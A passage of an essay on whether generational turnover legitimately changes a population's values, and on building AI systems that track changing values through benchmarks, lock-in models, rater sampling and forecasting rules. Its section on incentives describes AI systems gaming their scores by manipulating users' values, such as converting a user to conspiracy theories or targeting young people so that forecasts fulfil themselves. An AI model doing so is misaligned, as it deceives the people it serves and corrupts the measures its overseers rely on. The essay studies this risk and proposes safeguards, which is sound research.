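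Ferrara objects that six generations in a row could each overturn the constitution, and nothing in this approach would make their actions illegitimate. Gosseries accepts the point. Constant upheaval may be costly or destroy a country's identity. These are reasons to call it unwise, but an unwise decision can still be legitimate. Written constitutions have in any case lasted less than 20 years on average, which is close to the term Jefferson proposed for them.

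### What the living may owe the dead

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), Madison admired the idea but thought it went too far. He argued that nature gives the living a title only to the earth in its natural state, and that they owe something in return for the improvements the dead made. Some debts, such as those a country takes on to repel an invasion, serve people not yet born. Madison asked only that the burdens passed on not exceed the benefits.

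Madison also defended tacit assent, the idea that people accept existing laws if they do not object to them. He argued that without it, even majority rule would not bind newcomers, and every law would need a new unanimous vote whenever somebody came of age.

Neither argument implies that a population's present values include those of its dead. Suppose the founders of a village library left it to the village on condition that it stay free, and most villagers now think libraries should charge. On Madison's account, the villagers may have to keep the library free. Opinion in the village has still changed, and a survey that included the founders' views would misreport what villagers now think.

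Edmund Burke gave the past more authority. In Fernández Sarasola's account, Burke valued the English constitution because many generations had tested and improved it, and he warned that people who broke the links between generations would be little better than summer flies. Long survival is some evidence that an arrangement works. Gosseries can accept that, because living judges and voters may learn from earlier arguments without obeying the people who made them.

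### The case against counting turnover

The opposing argument is that a change of values has authority only if people reached it through reasons. In Country R, 90% of the oldest cohort did not support assisted dying. Some of them may have had good arguments, and their deaths did not show that those arguments were wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, developed a demanding version of this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had grown up further together, and it would act where their wishes converged. A new value would count because people's own standards, better informed, led them to it, so a change that came about only because some people died would not qualify.

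Turnover can still affect the outcome, because the extrapolation starts from the people alive when the AI begins its work. If better information would bring every cohort in Country R to 60% support, the AI would arrive at 60% whether it began in 2000 or 2020. But if every cohort would keep its present view after reflection, the AI would arrive at 30% if it began in 2000 and 50% if it began in 2020, and turnover alone would account for the difference.

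Nora Ammann, in *The Value Change Problem* (2023), argues that whether a value change is legitimate depends on how it comes about and how far people direct the process themselves. Ammann warns that AI systems could do harm both by causing illegitimate changes and by preventing legitimate ones. This account applies more naturally to a person whose values change than to cohort replacement, where one person dies with their values intact and another grows up with different ones.

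One reply is that the newcomers may have weighed reasons before they came of age, for instance in arguments at school or online. Such people never revised an adult opinion, but they did consider the question, and it would be strange to ignore their reasoning just because they were young at the time.

Old views often rest on no reasons. If the oldest cohort opposed assisted dying only because its parents did, it is unclear why that view should stand until someone refutes it, while the newest cohort must justify the view it inherited. Requiring reasons for a change but not for the earlier view favors whichever values came first.

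If the demand means that turnover may never change a population's values, then the dead must still be counted, which also leads to odd results. Giving all four cohorts in Country R equal weight would put support in 2020 at 40%, although it is 50% among the living. By 2080, four dead cohorts would outweigh three living ones.

In a more plausible version of the argument, everyone alive counts and the population's values really have changed, but the change is no evidence that the new values are better. This is compatible with the argument from membership, because membership determines whose values a system should represent, and it is reasons that bear on whether a change was an improvement.

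### Fair upbringing and fair admission

Some changes in a population seem wrong even to people who accept ordinary turnover. This suggests that turnover is a legitimate source of value change provided newcomers formed their values fairly and nobody manipulated who joined or left the population. Gosseries's comparison with medical instructions includes such a condition, since the patient's latest wishes prevail only if the patient is lucid and properly informed.

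Children learn a language, and often a religion, long before they can evaluate either, so fairness cannot require that they choose their values from nothing. A more realistic standard is that they later have access to opposing arguments and can change their minds without severe punishment. This standard would rule out schools that lie to pupils or hide evidence from them, but it would allow parents to bring up children in their own faith.

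The same standard has to apply to older cohorts. The cohort born in 1921–1940 may have grown up under censorship, which may partly explain its opposition to assisted dying. If a builder examines only the upbringing of newcomers, the fairness condition becomes another way of protecting existing values.

Doubting a view is also different from excluding the person who holds it. People with an unfair upbringing still have interests, and decisions still affect them. The unfairness is a reason to be less confident that the view is really theirs, or that they would keep it if they heard the other side.

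### Whether any observed change shows what is right

One could still take the more skeptical position that no observed change, whether from turnover or persuasion, can show what is right. In *Moral Progress Vs. the Simple Passage of Time* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguishes moral progress from the passage of time. He regards the growing acceptance of homosexuality as progress because he endorses the change, not because it is recent. He also does not plan to defer to whatever he happens to believe when he is older. He cares instead about what someone would think after doing the kinds of things that lead to better moral views.

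The recent fall in American acceptance of same-sex relations illustrates the distinction. If the latest opinion were right because it was the latest, greater acceptance would have been right in 2021 and less acceptance right three years later. The fall occurred within cohorts, so deferring only to changes of mind would not avoid this problem.

The economist Robin Hanson is more pessimistic. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argues that competition between many small cultures used to eliminate harmful norms, because cultures that adopted them tended to shrink or to copy more successful neighbors. The world now has fewer, larger cultures, and peace and wealth protect them from the effects of bad norms. Norms still change quickly, so they may drift in harmful directions for a long time before anything corrects them. This argument applies about equally whether norms drift through cohort replacement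 or through adults copying prestigious people.

Hanson judges a culture by whether it survives and grows, which is different from whether its values are good. A brutal culture, for example, may spread by conquest. But his argument undermines the assumption that a long trend must have had some merit.

In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Sauer takes the opposite view, arguing that the filters through which one generation passes its morality to the next favor improvement and that institutions preserve the gains. On this account, progress happens more in institutions than in individual minds, so a society could improve through cohort replacement even if few adults changed their views. Sauer does not claim that progress is guaranteed, and expects periods of decline.

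Even if Sauer is right about the long run, a general tendency is weak evidence about a particular change. Suppose two-thirds of changes in values were improvements. Someone who adopted every change would be wrong a third of the time, without knowing which changes were mistakes.

Under the skeptical position, observed changes in values are no guide, so somebody has to judge which ones are improvements. A builder who does so may end up replacing the population's values with the builder's own. Counting the living equally is appealing partly because it gives nobody that power.

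### Planck's principle

Science offers a partial test of whether turnover improves beliefs, because evidence is a standard independent of anyone's opinion. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, rather than because the opponents are persuaded. Historians and economists call this Planck's principle.

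David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's claim in *Planck's Principle* (1978), using 67 British scientists who were already adults when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Those who accepted evolution by 1869 had been about 40 on average when the book appeared, and those who still rejected it had been about 48. Older scientists were somewhat more resistant, as Planck would have expected, but age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance (a correlation below about 0.32). Everyone in the sample who accepted evolution did so as an adult, so turnover played no part in their acceptance.

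Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin found a larger role for death in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died during their careers with similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published about 21% fewer articles in the field, while other scientists published about 9% more. If collaborators had written 20 of every 100 articles in a field, they would now write about 16 and other scientists about 87. This is a modest change in numbers, but the other scientists' articles drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

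Few of the stars directly controlled journals or grants when they died. Outsiders seem mainly to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure and a close-knit group of colleagues. The study compares outsiders with collaborators, not young scientists with old ones, so it is not direct evidence about cohorts. But it does show that a death can bring attention to neglected ideas without changing their opponents' minds.

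This is a point in favor of turnover, and it may also apply to moral questions where a respected older group discourages dissent. But the comparison extends no further, because no experiment could show whether the newest adults in Country R are right about assisted dying. In a scientific field, later experiments can show whether the outsiders were right, and citations give an imperfect early sign.

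### Five test cases

The positions differ more clearly on five cases than on ordinary turnover. For each case, the table shows whether each position implies that the resulting change in the population's values is legitimate. It uses the stricter form of the argument from reasons, in which only changes reached through reasons count. The skeptical position has no column because it implies in every case that the change is no evidence of what is right.

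| Case | Only the living count | Only reasons count | Turnover counts if fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| An epidemic kills mainly the old | Yes | No | Yes, if nobody used it to remove opponents |
| A government expels a minority | Depends on who counts as a member | No | No |
| A state indoctrinates children | Yes | No | No |
| A group has many more children | Yes | Only if the children weighed reasons | Yes, if the children can question and leave |
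| People live much longer, so turnover slows | Yes | Yes, since no reasons are lost | Yes, if newcomers still get a fair say |

In the country from the 60/40/20 table, approval in 2020 was 80% among the young, 60% in middle age and 40% among the old. Suppose an epidemic then kills half of the oldest group. Average approval rises from 60% to 64%, although nobody has changed their mind or come of age.

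Anyone who accepts ordinary turnover will find it hard to reject this change, because old age would have removed the same people within 20 years. The epidemic is a disaster, but the survivors are the only people left whose values a system could follow. It would be different if a government withheld treatment from the old because of their opinions. On the fairness view, a system should then use 60%, the average if the victims had lived.

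Suppose a minority makes up 20% of adults, and 20% of its members approve of some practice, compared with 70% of everyone else. Overall approval is 60%. If the government expels the minority, approval rises to 70%.

The expelled people are still alive, so Jefferson's principle does not exclude them. Supporters of the membership argument need a separate account of who belongs, one that does not leave the decision to whoever controls the border. Gosseries's principle helps because the expulsion affects nobody more than the people expelled, which gives them a strong claim to a say in it.

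Mass murder is a harder case for that principle, which gives the dead no say in later decisions. A defender can reply that the killers' decision was illegitimate because the victims were still alive when the killers made it. But that doesn't settle whether 70% is now the country's legitimate level of approval. On the fairness view, a government may not change a country's values by removing the people who disagree, so the figure should stay at 60%. That correction becomes more speculative with time, because nobody can know what the victims' children would have thought.

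**Indoctrination.** Suppose that from 2020 the state's schools teach only one side of the question and punish dissent. All the new adults of 2040 then approve of the practice, whereas only 80% would have otherwise. If the older cohorts keep their views, overall approval in 2040 is 80% instead of about 73%.

This case is the most damaging to the simple membership argument, because a government could give the next cohort whatever values it liked and then claim to be following the people. Excluding the new adults would not solve the problem, because they are the victims, and their views on wages, health care and everything else still matter. It makes more sense to discount only the opinion the schools imposed, and to find out what these people think once they have heard the other side.

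Suppose a group makes up 10% of parents and has four children per couple, while everyone else has two. If all children keep their parents' values, the group's share rises to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64% over the next four generations. Real effects of fertility differences, such as the effect on American opposition to same-sex marriage, have been much smaller.

Large and small families both pass on their values without argument, but large families pass them on to more children. A critic could object that a group with large families is therefore winning by births instead of arguments, but giving less weight to people from those families would deny them equal standing because of a choice their parents made.

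The children's freedom to leave matters more, both morally and numerically. If a quarter of the group's children adopt the majority's values in each generation, and nobody moves the other way, the group's share after four generations is 28% instead of 64%. A community therefore gains influence unfairly if it keeps its children by isolating them from other views or cutting off those who leave, but not if they stay because they find its way of life attractive.

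If people lived to 200 instead of 80, cohort replacement would slow down. Once the ages had evened out, 20 years of turnover would replace 11% of adults instead of 33%, and Jefferson's term would grow from 30 years to 90. If adults never changed their minds, the population's values would change about a third as fast for the same difference between incoming and outgoing cohorts. Mannheim's society in which one generation lives forever is the extreme case.

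Some people see the role of cohort replacement in value change as an argument against extending life. Newcomers can examine inherited views with less attachment to them, so a society that stopped replacing its members might stop improving. This argument assumes that newcomers' values tend to be better, which skeptics dispute. Most past generations would have been appalled by some of what people value today, and today's adults may feel the same about their distant successors. Even if turnover did improve values on average, letting people die would be a terrible way to improve them when persuasion is available.

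Persuasion could replace cohort turnover more fully on some topics than on others. Most of the long rise in American acceptance of same-sex relations occurred within cohorts, so much of it might have happened even if nobody had died. Attitudes to abortion, which seem to settle early in life, might have changed much less. Nobody has data on how open to argument people would be at 150. A treatment that kept brains young might also keep minds more flexible.

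The fairness view raises a different concern, which is that adults under 40 would make up 11% of the electorate instead of 33%, and the same older majority could outvote them for a century. Tremmel's regular reviews would give newcomers a chance to reopen old decisions, but no extra votes. The findings of Azoulay and colleagues suggest a further difficulty, because scientists who now wait for a leading figure to die before entering a field could wait more than a hundred years. A long-lived society might need term limits on powerful posts so that new people and ideas could enter before the incumbents die.

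## Building a system that tracks changing values

A value-tracking system is an AI system designed to update its model of human values as they change. Most work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, does not provide for such updates. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, found that researchers often treat alignment as static, although people's values may change as they use AI.

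### ProgressGym

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious attempt to build a system that tracks changing values. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, almost all of it in English, and divided it by century. They then further trained two language models, a small and a large version of Llama 3, on each century's text. The resulting 18 models, two for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, stand in for the people of their time. They used a questionnaire on moral dilemmas, priorities and worldviews to summarize each model's values as 19 numbers.

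ProgressGym sets an AI system three tasks:

- **Following.** The system receives the preferences of one century after another and has to match each in turn.
- **Predicting.** The system receives the same preferences but scores higher the more it resembles later centuries.
- **Co-evolving.** The system and the human stand-in influence each other. At each step, the researchers train the stand-in on answers from the next century's model and then on the system's own answers. The system scores well if the stand-in comes to resemble later centuries.

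Qiu and colleagues tried two kinds of method. "Lifelong" methods retrain the system on each century's preferences as they arrive. "Extrapolative" methods extend the trend in preferences and train the system on the result. For example, if people preferred answer B in one century (coded −1) and answer A in the next (+1), a straight line gives +3 for the century after, and the system trains on that comparison three times. A more elaborate version fits a curve to three centuries of preferences and extends it two centuries ahead.

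| Task | Perfect score | Best lifelong method | Best straight-line method | Best curved method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 8 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Predicting | 45 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
| Co-evolving | 45 | 38.6 | 36.5 | 39.0 |

Explicit forecasting helped little. A system that simply followed current values scored best even on the prediction task. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory.

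The scores are also hard to interpret. They add up cosine similarities, which measure whether two lists of numbers have similar proportions, and lists of probabilities tend to score high on this measure. Suppose one population approves of three practices at rates of 80%, 60% and 40%, and another at rates of 40%, 60% and 80%. Their similarity is 0.86, although they rank the practices in opposite order. The best follower averaged 0.88 per century. The results do not include a score for a system that never updates, so readers cannot tell how much of that 0.88 came from following the changes in values.

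### What centuries of text can show

Each step in ProgressGym covers a century, long enough to replace almost the entire adult population. Differences between one century's text and the next therefore reflect both generational turnover and people changing their minds, and the two can't be separated using this data. The co-evolving task trains a single stand-in for humans from century to century, as if one person had lived for 800 years and kept changing their mind. Qiu and colleagues discuss several limitations, including the narrow range of cultures and changes in the mix of sources over time, but not generational turnover.

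Authors' birth years would help separate cohort replacement from persuasion, as they did in the study of literary change by Underwood, Kiley and colleagues. ProgressGym instead dates texts by edition. One of its sample records is an 1831 abridgment of a book by Lord Kames, who died in 1782, so its nineteenth-century models learn partly from eighteenth-century writing. People still read Kames in 1831, but a reprint is poor evidence of what they believed.

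The historical models may also be too modern. Underwood (2025) warns in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* that models trained in the present may carry today's knowledge and norms into the past. When Qiu and colleagues asked a thirteenth-century model about God and the King, its answer included "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds more like a modern textbook than a medieval subject.

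Training a model only on old text avoids this problem. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did so in *A Language Model from 1913*, using 54 billion tokens (word fragments) of historical text. But old text over-represents people who could write and whose writing survived. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, adds that a model of texts may not capture how the people who wrote them thought.

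### Models of value lock-in

Work since ProgressGym has concentrated on value lock-in, in which AI helps make one set of values permanent. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), written by ProgressGym's lead author and others, models an AI adviser that learns from its users while they learn from it. The users do not realize the adviser is partly repeating their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The group becomes confident in a false belief if the number of users, multiplied by the adviser's trust in them and by their trust in the adviser, exceeds 1. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough. The proof concerns questions with a right answer, so it applies to values only by analogy.

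They also examined a year of real ChatGPT conversations. The range of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages narrowed over time with GPT-4 but widened with GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates. A change in who was using the site could produce the same pattern, so they also compared the same heavy users before and after updates. All six measures of diversity fell, but only two declines were statistically significant.

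Google DeepMind's Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. People adjust their values to their neighbors and to a changing environment, while the assistant pulls them back towards its record of what they used to value. For one person in a steadily changing environment, the delay is:

steps behind = (α + λ) / (λ × w)

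Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its record, and w is how fast the person adapts. With the study's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the person lags 40 steps behind the environment, compared with 20 if the assistant has no pull. If the assistant updates its record five times as fast, the lag falls to 24 steps.

Tomašev and colleagues measure well-being by how closely values fit the environment, so in their model every delay in value change does harm. But a delay might also protect people from a passing fashion or a propaganda campaign. They propose that the assistant reduce its influence when a person's values no longer fit, which requires somebody to decide which values would fit.

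Their main model also follows the same 1,000 people throughout, without births or deaths. If newcomers arrived with assistants that had no record of older users, the pull towards the past would slow changes of mind but would not affect turnover. In Kranjac and Wagmiller's figures for American acceptance of same-sex relations, assistants that halved the change within cohorts between 1973 and 2018 would have cut the rise by almost 14 points and made turnover the larger part of what remained. If newcomers' assistants instead started with a record learned from older users, they could also slow turnover's effect.

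AI can also change the makeup of a population directly. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a moral AI that commits its users to cooperate, which gives selfish people a material advantage. In the model, the share of people disposed to cooperate then shrinks through selection, even though no one is persuaded to be selfish.

### Choosing and sampling the target population

A builder first has to decide whose values the system should track. Its own users are the easiest group to study, but they may be unusually young. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports a small experiment in which 47 of the 56 younger participants (84%) had used a language model before, compared with 9 of the 74 older ones (12%).

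To track the values of all living adults, the builder needs a sample that resembles them. Many companies train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid raters judge the models' answers. Suppose a company in the 60/40/20 country recruits mostly young raters in 2020.

| Age group | Approval in 2020 | Share of adults | Share of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 80% | 33.3% | 70% |
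| 40–59 | 60% | 33.3% | 20% |
| 60–79 | 40% | 33.3% | 10% |
| Average approval | – | 60% | 72% |

The raters' average is 0.7 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 72%. Approval in this country rises by about one point a year, so an error of 12 points equals 12 years of change. In 2000, the same mix of raters would have reported 52% approval when the true figure was 40%. A system that acts on majority opinion would have changed its behavior about ten years before a majority approved.

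A change in the mix of raters can also look like a change in values. If the company's next group is 50% young, 30% middle-aged and 20% old, approval will appear to fall from 72% to 66% although nobody has changed their mind.

The company can correct for age by giving each older rater more weight. This makes the estimate less precise, because 1,000 weighted raters provide about as much information as 550 chosen at random. Weighting also works only if older raters think like other older people. If 60% of the older raters approve but only 40% of all people their age do, the weighted average will be 67% when the true figure is 60%.

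The invented mix is plausible. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) used 1,095 raters, of whom about 73% were 40 or younger, 22% were 41 to 60 and 4% were over 60. With approval rates like those in the table, about 74% of such a group would approve.

Even a representative group may give answers that do not reflect its values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026) point out that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A builder who filters raters this way should check whether the filter removes more people from some cohorts than others.

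### Whose views the models already reflect

Language models have their own age skew. According to *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), research from 2023 found that people aged 65 and over were among the groups whose opinions were least well represented by models' default answers. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026) found a similar skew in fiction, with models mostly writing about younger adults when the prompt didn't specify a character's age.

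The skew may be much smaller when a prompt specifies an age. *SocioBench* (2025) tested how well models predicted individual survey respondents' answers. On questions about citizenship, GPT-4o was right 44% of the time for people aged 18 to 25 and 46% for those over 65, and on questions about the environment it was right about 38% of the time for both groups. These models were about equally poor at representing young and old, so the main risk is that a builder will treat a model's default answer as everyone's.

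Training text could also skew a model towards the past, because people's writing stays in the data after they die. If a model learned equally from all four cohorts in the 60/40/20 country, including the one that died before 2020, its estimate would be 50%. A builder who combined this model with the young raters might get a figure close to the true 60% because the two errors happened to cancel. Underwood's warning about anachronism suggests that recent text usually dominates, but the balance may differ by topic.

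### Storing turnover and changes of mind separately

A system that stores only a population's averages cannot later work out why they changed. To separate turnover from change within cohorts, it needs to keep each answer together with:

- the person's year of birth
- the date and exact wording of the question
- how the person was recruited and interviewed
- a code linking the answer to the same person's earlier answers, if there are any

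The wording of a question matters because AI may change what people are being asked about. *The Specification Trap* (2025) gives the example of honesty, which raises new questions once millions of people use AI to write. A cohort might answer an old question about honesty differently because the question now brings different situations to mind.

The record should also include the cause of a change. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that models of human values should distinguish changes of mind that people would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. Cohort replacement fits neither description, since people who have just entered the adult population have no earlier adult view to change. It needs its own category, with notes on how the newcomers formed their values.

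### Deciding which changes alter behavior

A builder who thinks only reasons can justify a change in values might program the system to ignore turnover. In the 60/40/20 country, the system would still put approval at 40% in 2020, because the entire rise came from turnover. By 2060, everyone who was an adult there in 2000 would be dead, so the system would be following the values of people who can no longer change their minds.

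The risk of lock-in is a reason not to ignore cohort turnover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asks readers to imagine AI trained in the 1960s, when many people would have seen nothing wrong with the moral defects it absorbed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a regime could secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters far more easily than from human ones. Human supporters also die, and their successors may disagree with them.

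Following every change is also dangerous, because a government could steer the system by indoctrinating children. One compromise is to use different rules for what the system reports and what it does. Its estimate of public opinion would include everyone alive, so it would report 60% in 2020, along with how the cohorts differ. Before changing how the system acts on a serious matter, its operators would check that the shift had lasted for several surveys, that newcomers had been free to hear opposing views, and that the system had not caused the shift itself.

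### The incentive to shape values

That last check is necessary because a system scored on how well it matches people's future values can improve its score by changing those values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a man called Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates each exposure at −100, but he will rate each one at +100 once he believes the theories.

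If the system's score depends on how Bob feels at each step, converting him lowers the score by 100 points at the first step and raises it by 100 at every later step. Over three or more steps, converting him is the system's best strategy. If only his final preferences count, converting him raises the score even in a single step. Scoring by his initial preferences protects him from conversion if he starts as a skeptic, but if he already believes the theories, the system does best by keeping him a believer.

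Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a system and conclude that all of them either risk unwanted influence or make the system too cautious. One method allows only behavior that every possible version of Bob would rate at least as highly as having no AI, which in this example rules out everything except doing nothing.

The same incentive can operate on a whole population. Suppose a system forecasts in 2020 that approval in the 60/40/20 country will reach 80% by 2040, and that the figure would be 73% without its influence. It could make the forecast come true by raising approval by about 7 points among all adults, or by 20 points among the newcomers, who will make up a third of adults. If its training rewards accurate forecasts, any behavior that happens to move people towards the forecast will become more common, even if nobody programmed the system to manipulate people. *Predicting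 what future people value*, an introduction to this kind of research, lists among the field's open questions whether forecasts of values might fulfill or defeat themselves.

Both strategies require the same total amount of persuasion, so targeting the young is better only if they are easier to reach or to change. Both may be true, since far more young people use language models, at least in the small experiment above, and young white Americans' views of the police changed more than their elders' after George Floyd's death. The scoring date can also favor targeting the young. If the score depends on values in 2060, persuading people who were 40 or over in 2020 does not help the system, because everyone that old in this country will have died by then.

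Children's values could be even easier to shape, but there is little evidence for this. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues list teaching in schools among the roles language models already fill. However, the large experiments on AI persuasion mostly involved adults, so they do not show how readily children adopt values from a chatbot or how long the effect lasts.

ProgressGym handles this incentive inconsistently. In its following and predicting tasks, the system cannot alter the historical record, so it has nothing to gain from influence. In the co-evolving task, it earns points by moving the human stand-in towards the values of later centuries. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues describe their approach as value-neutral, but this scoring counts the direction history took as progress.

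One safeguard is to compare people who use the system with a randomly chosen group who do not. Suppose 90% of newcomers with access approve of the practice in 2040, compared with 80% of those without. The system would then use 80% for all newcomers, which puts overall approval at 73% instead of 77%. This resembles one of the eight options that Carroll and colleagues examine, which judges a system by the preferences people would have had without it. However, the safeguard discards good influence along with bad, and the system may still influence people without access through friends who have it.

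### Rules for using forecasts

Ghenis, who proposes using forecasts of values to guide AI, does not think that a forecast has moral authority by itself. Choosing which conditions to assume and how to weight different groups is a political decision, so Ghenis recommends five rules:

1. Builders publish their forecasting method before they deploy a system that uses it.
2. They regularly test forecasts against new surveys and publish the results.
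3. People other than AI developers help choose the scenarios that forecasts assume.
4. People can appeal when they dispute a forecast.
5. Nobody uses a forecast to override people's explicit present preferences without a democratic mandate.

Builders would also disclose which model they used, when its training data ended, how they weighted demographic groups, and how accurate its past forecasts were. Publishing the demographic weights would let outsiders spot a sample like the one that produced the 72% figure.

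The fifth rule conflicts with other advice in the same paper. Ghenis treats the recent fall in American acceptance of same-sex relations as noise and says alignment should follow the longer upward trend. But the lower figure was the public's most recent answer, so the fifth rule would require a builder to get a mandate before acting on the trend instead.

The rules also don't require builders to measure how much their own system has changed the values it tracks, though a comparison group would make this possible. They don't specify how long a democratic mandate lasts, either. In the 60/40/20 country, a third of the adults who could have voted for a mandate in 2020 will be dead by 2040, and an equal number of newcomers will have had no say in it. An expiry date, like the one Jefferson wanted for laws, would let the newcomers renew the mandate or withdraw it.
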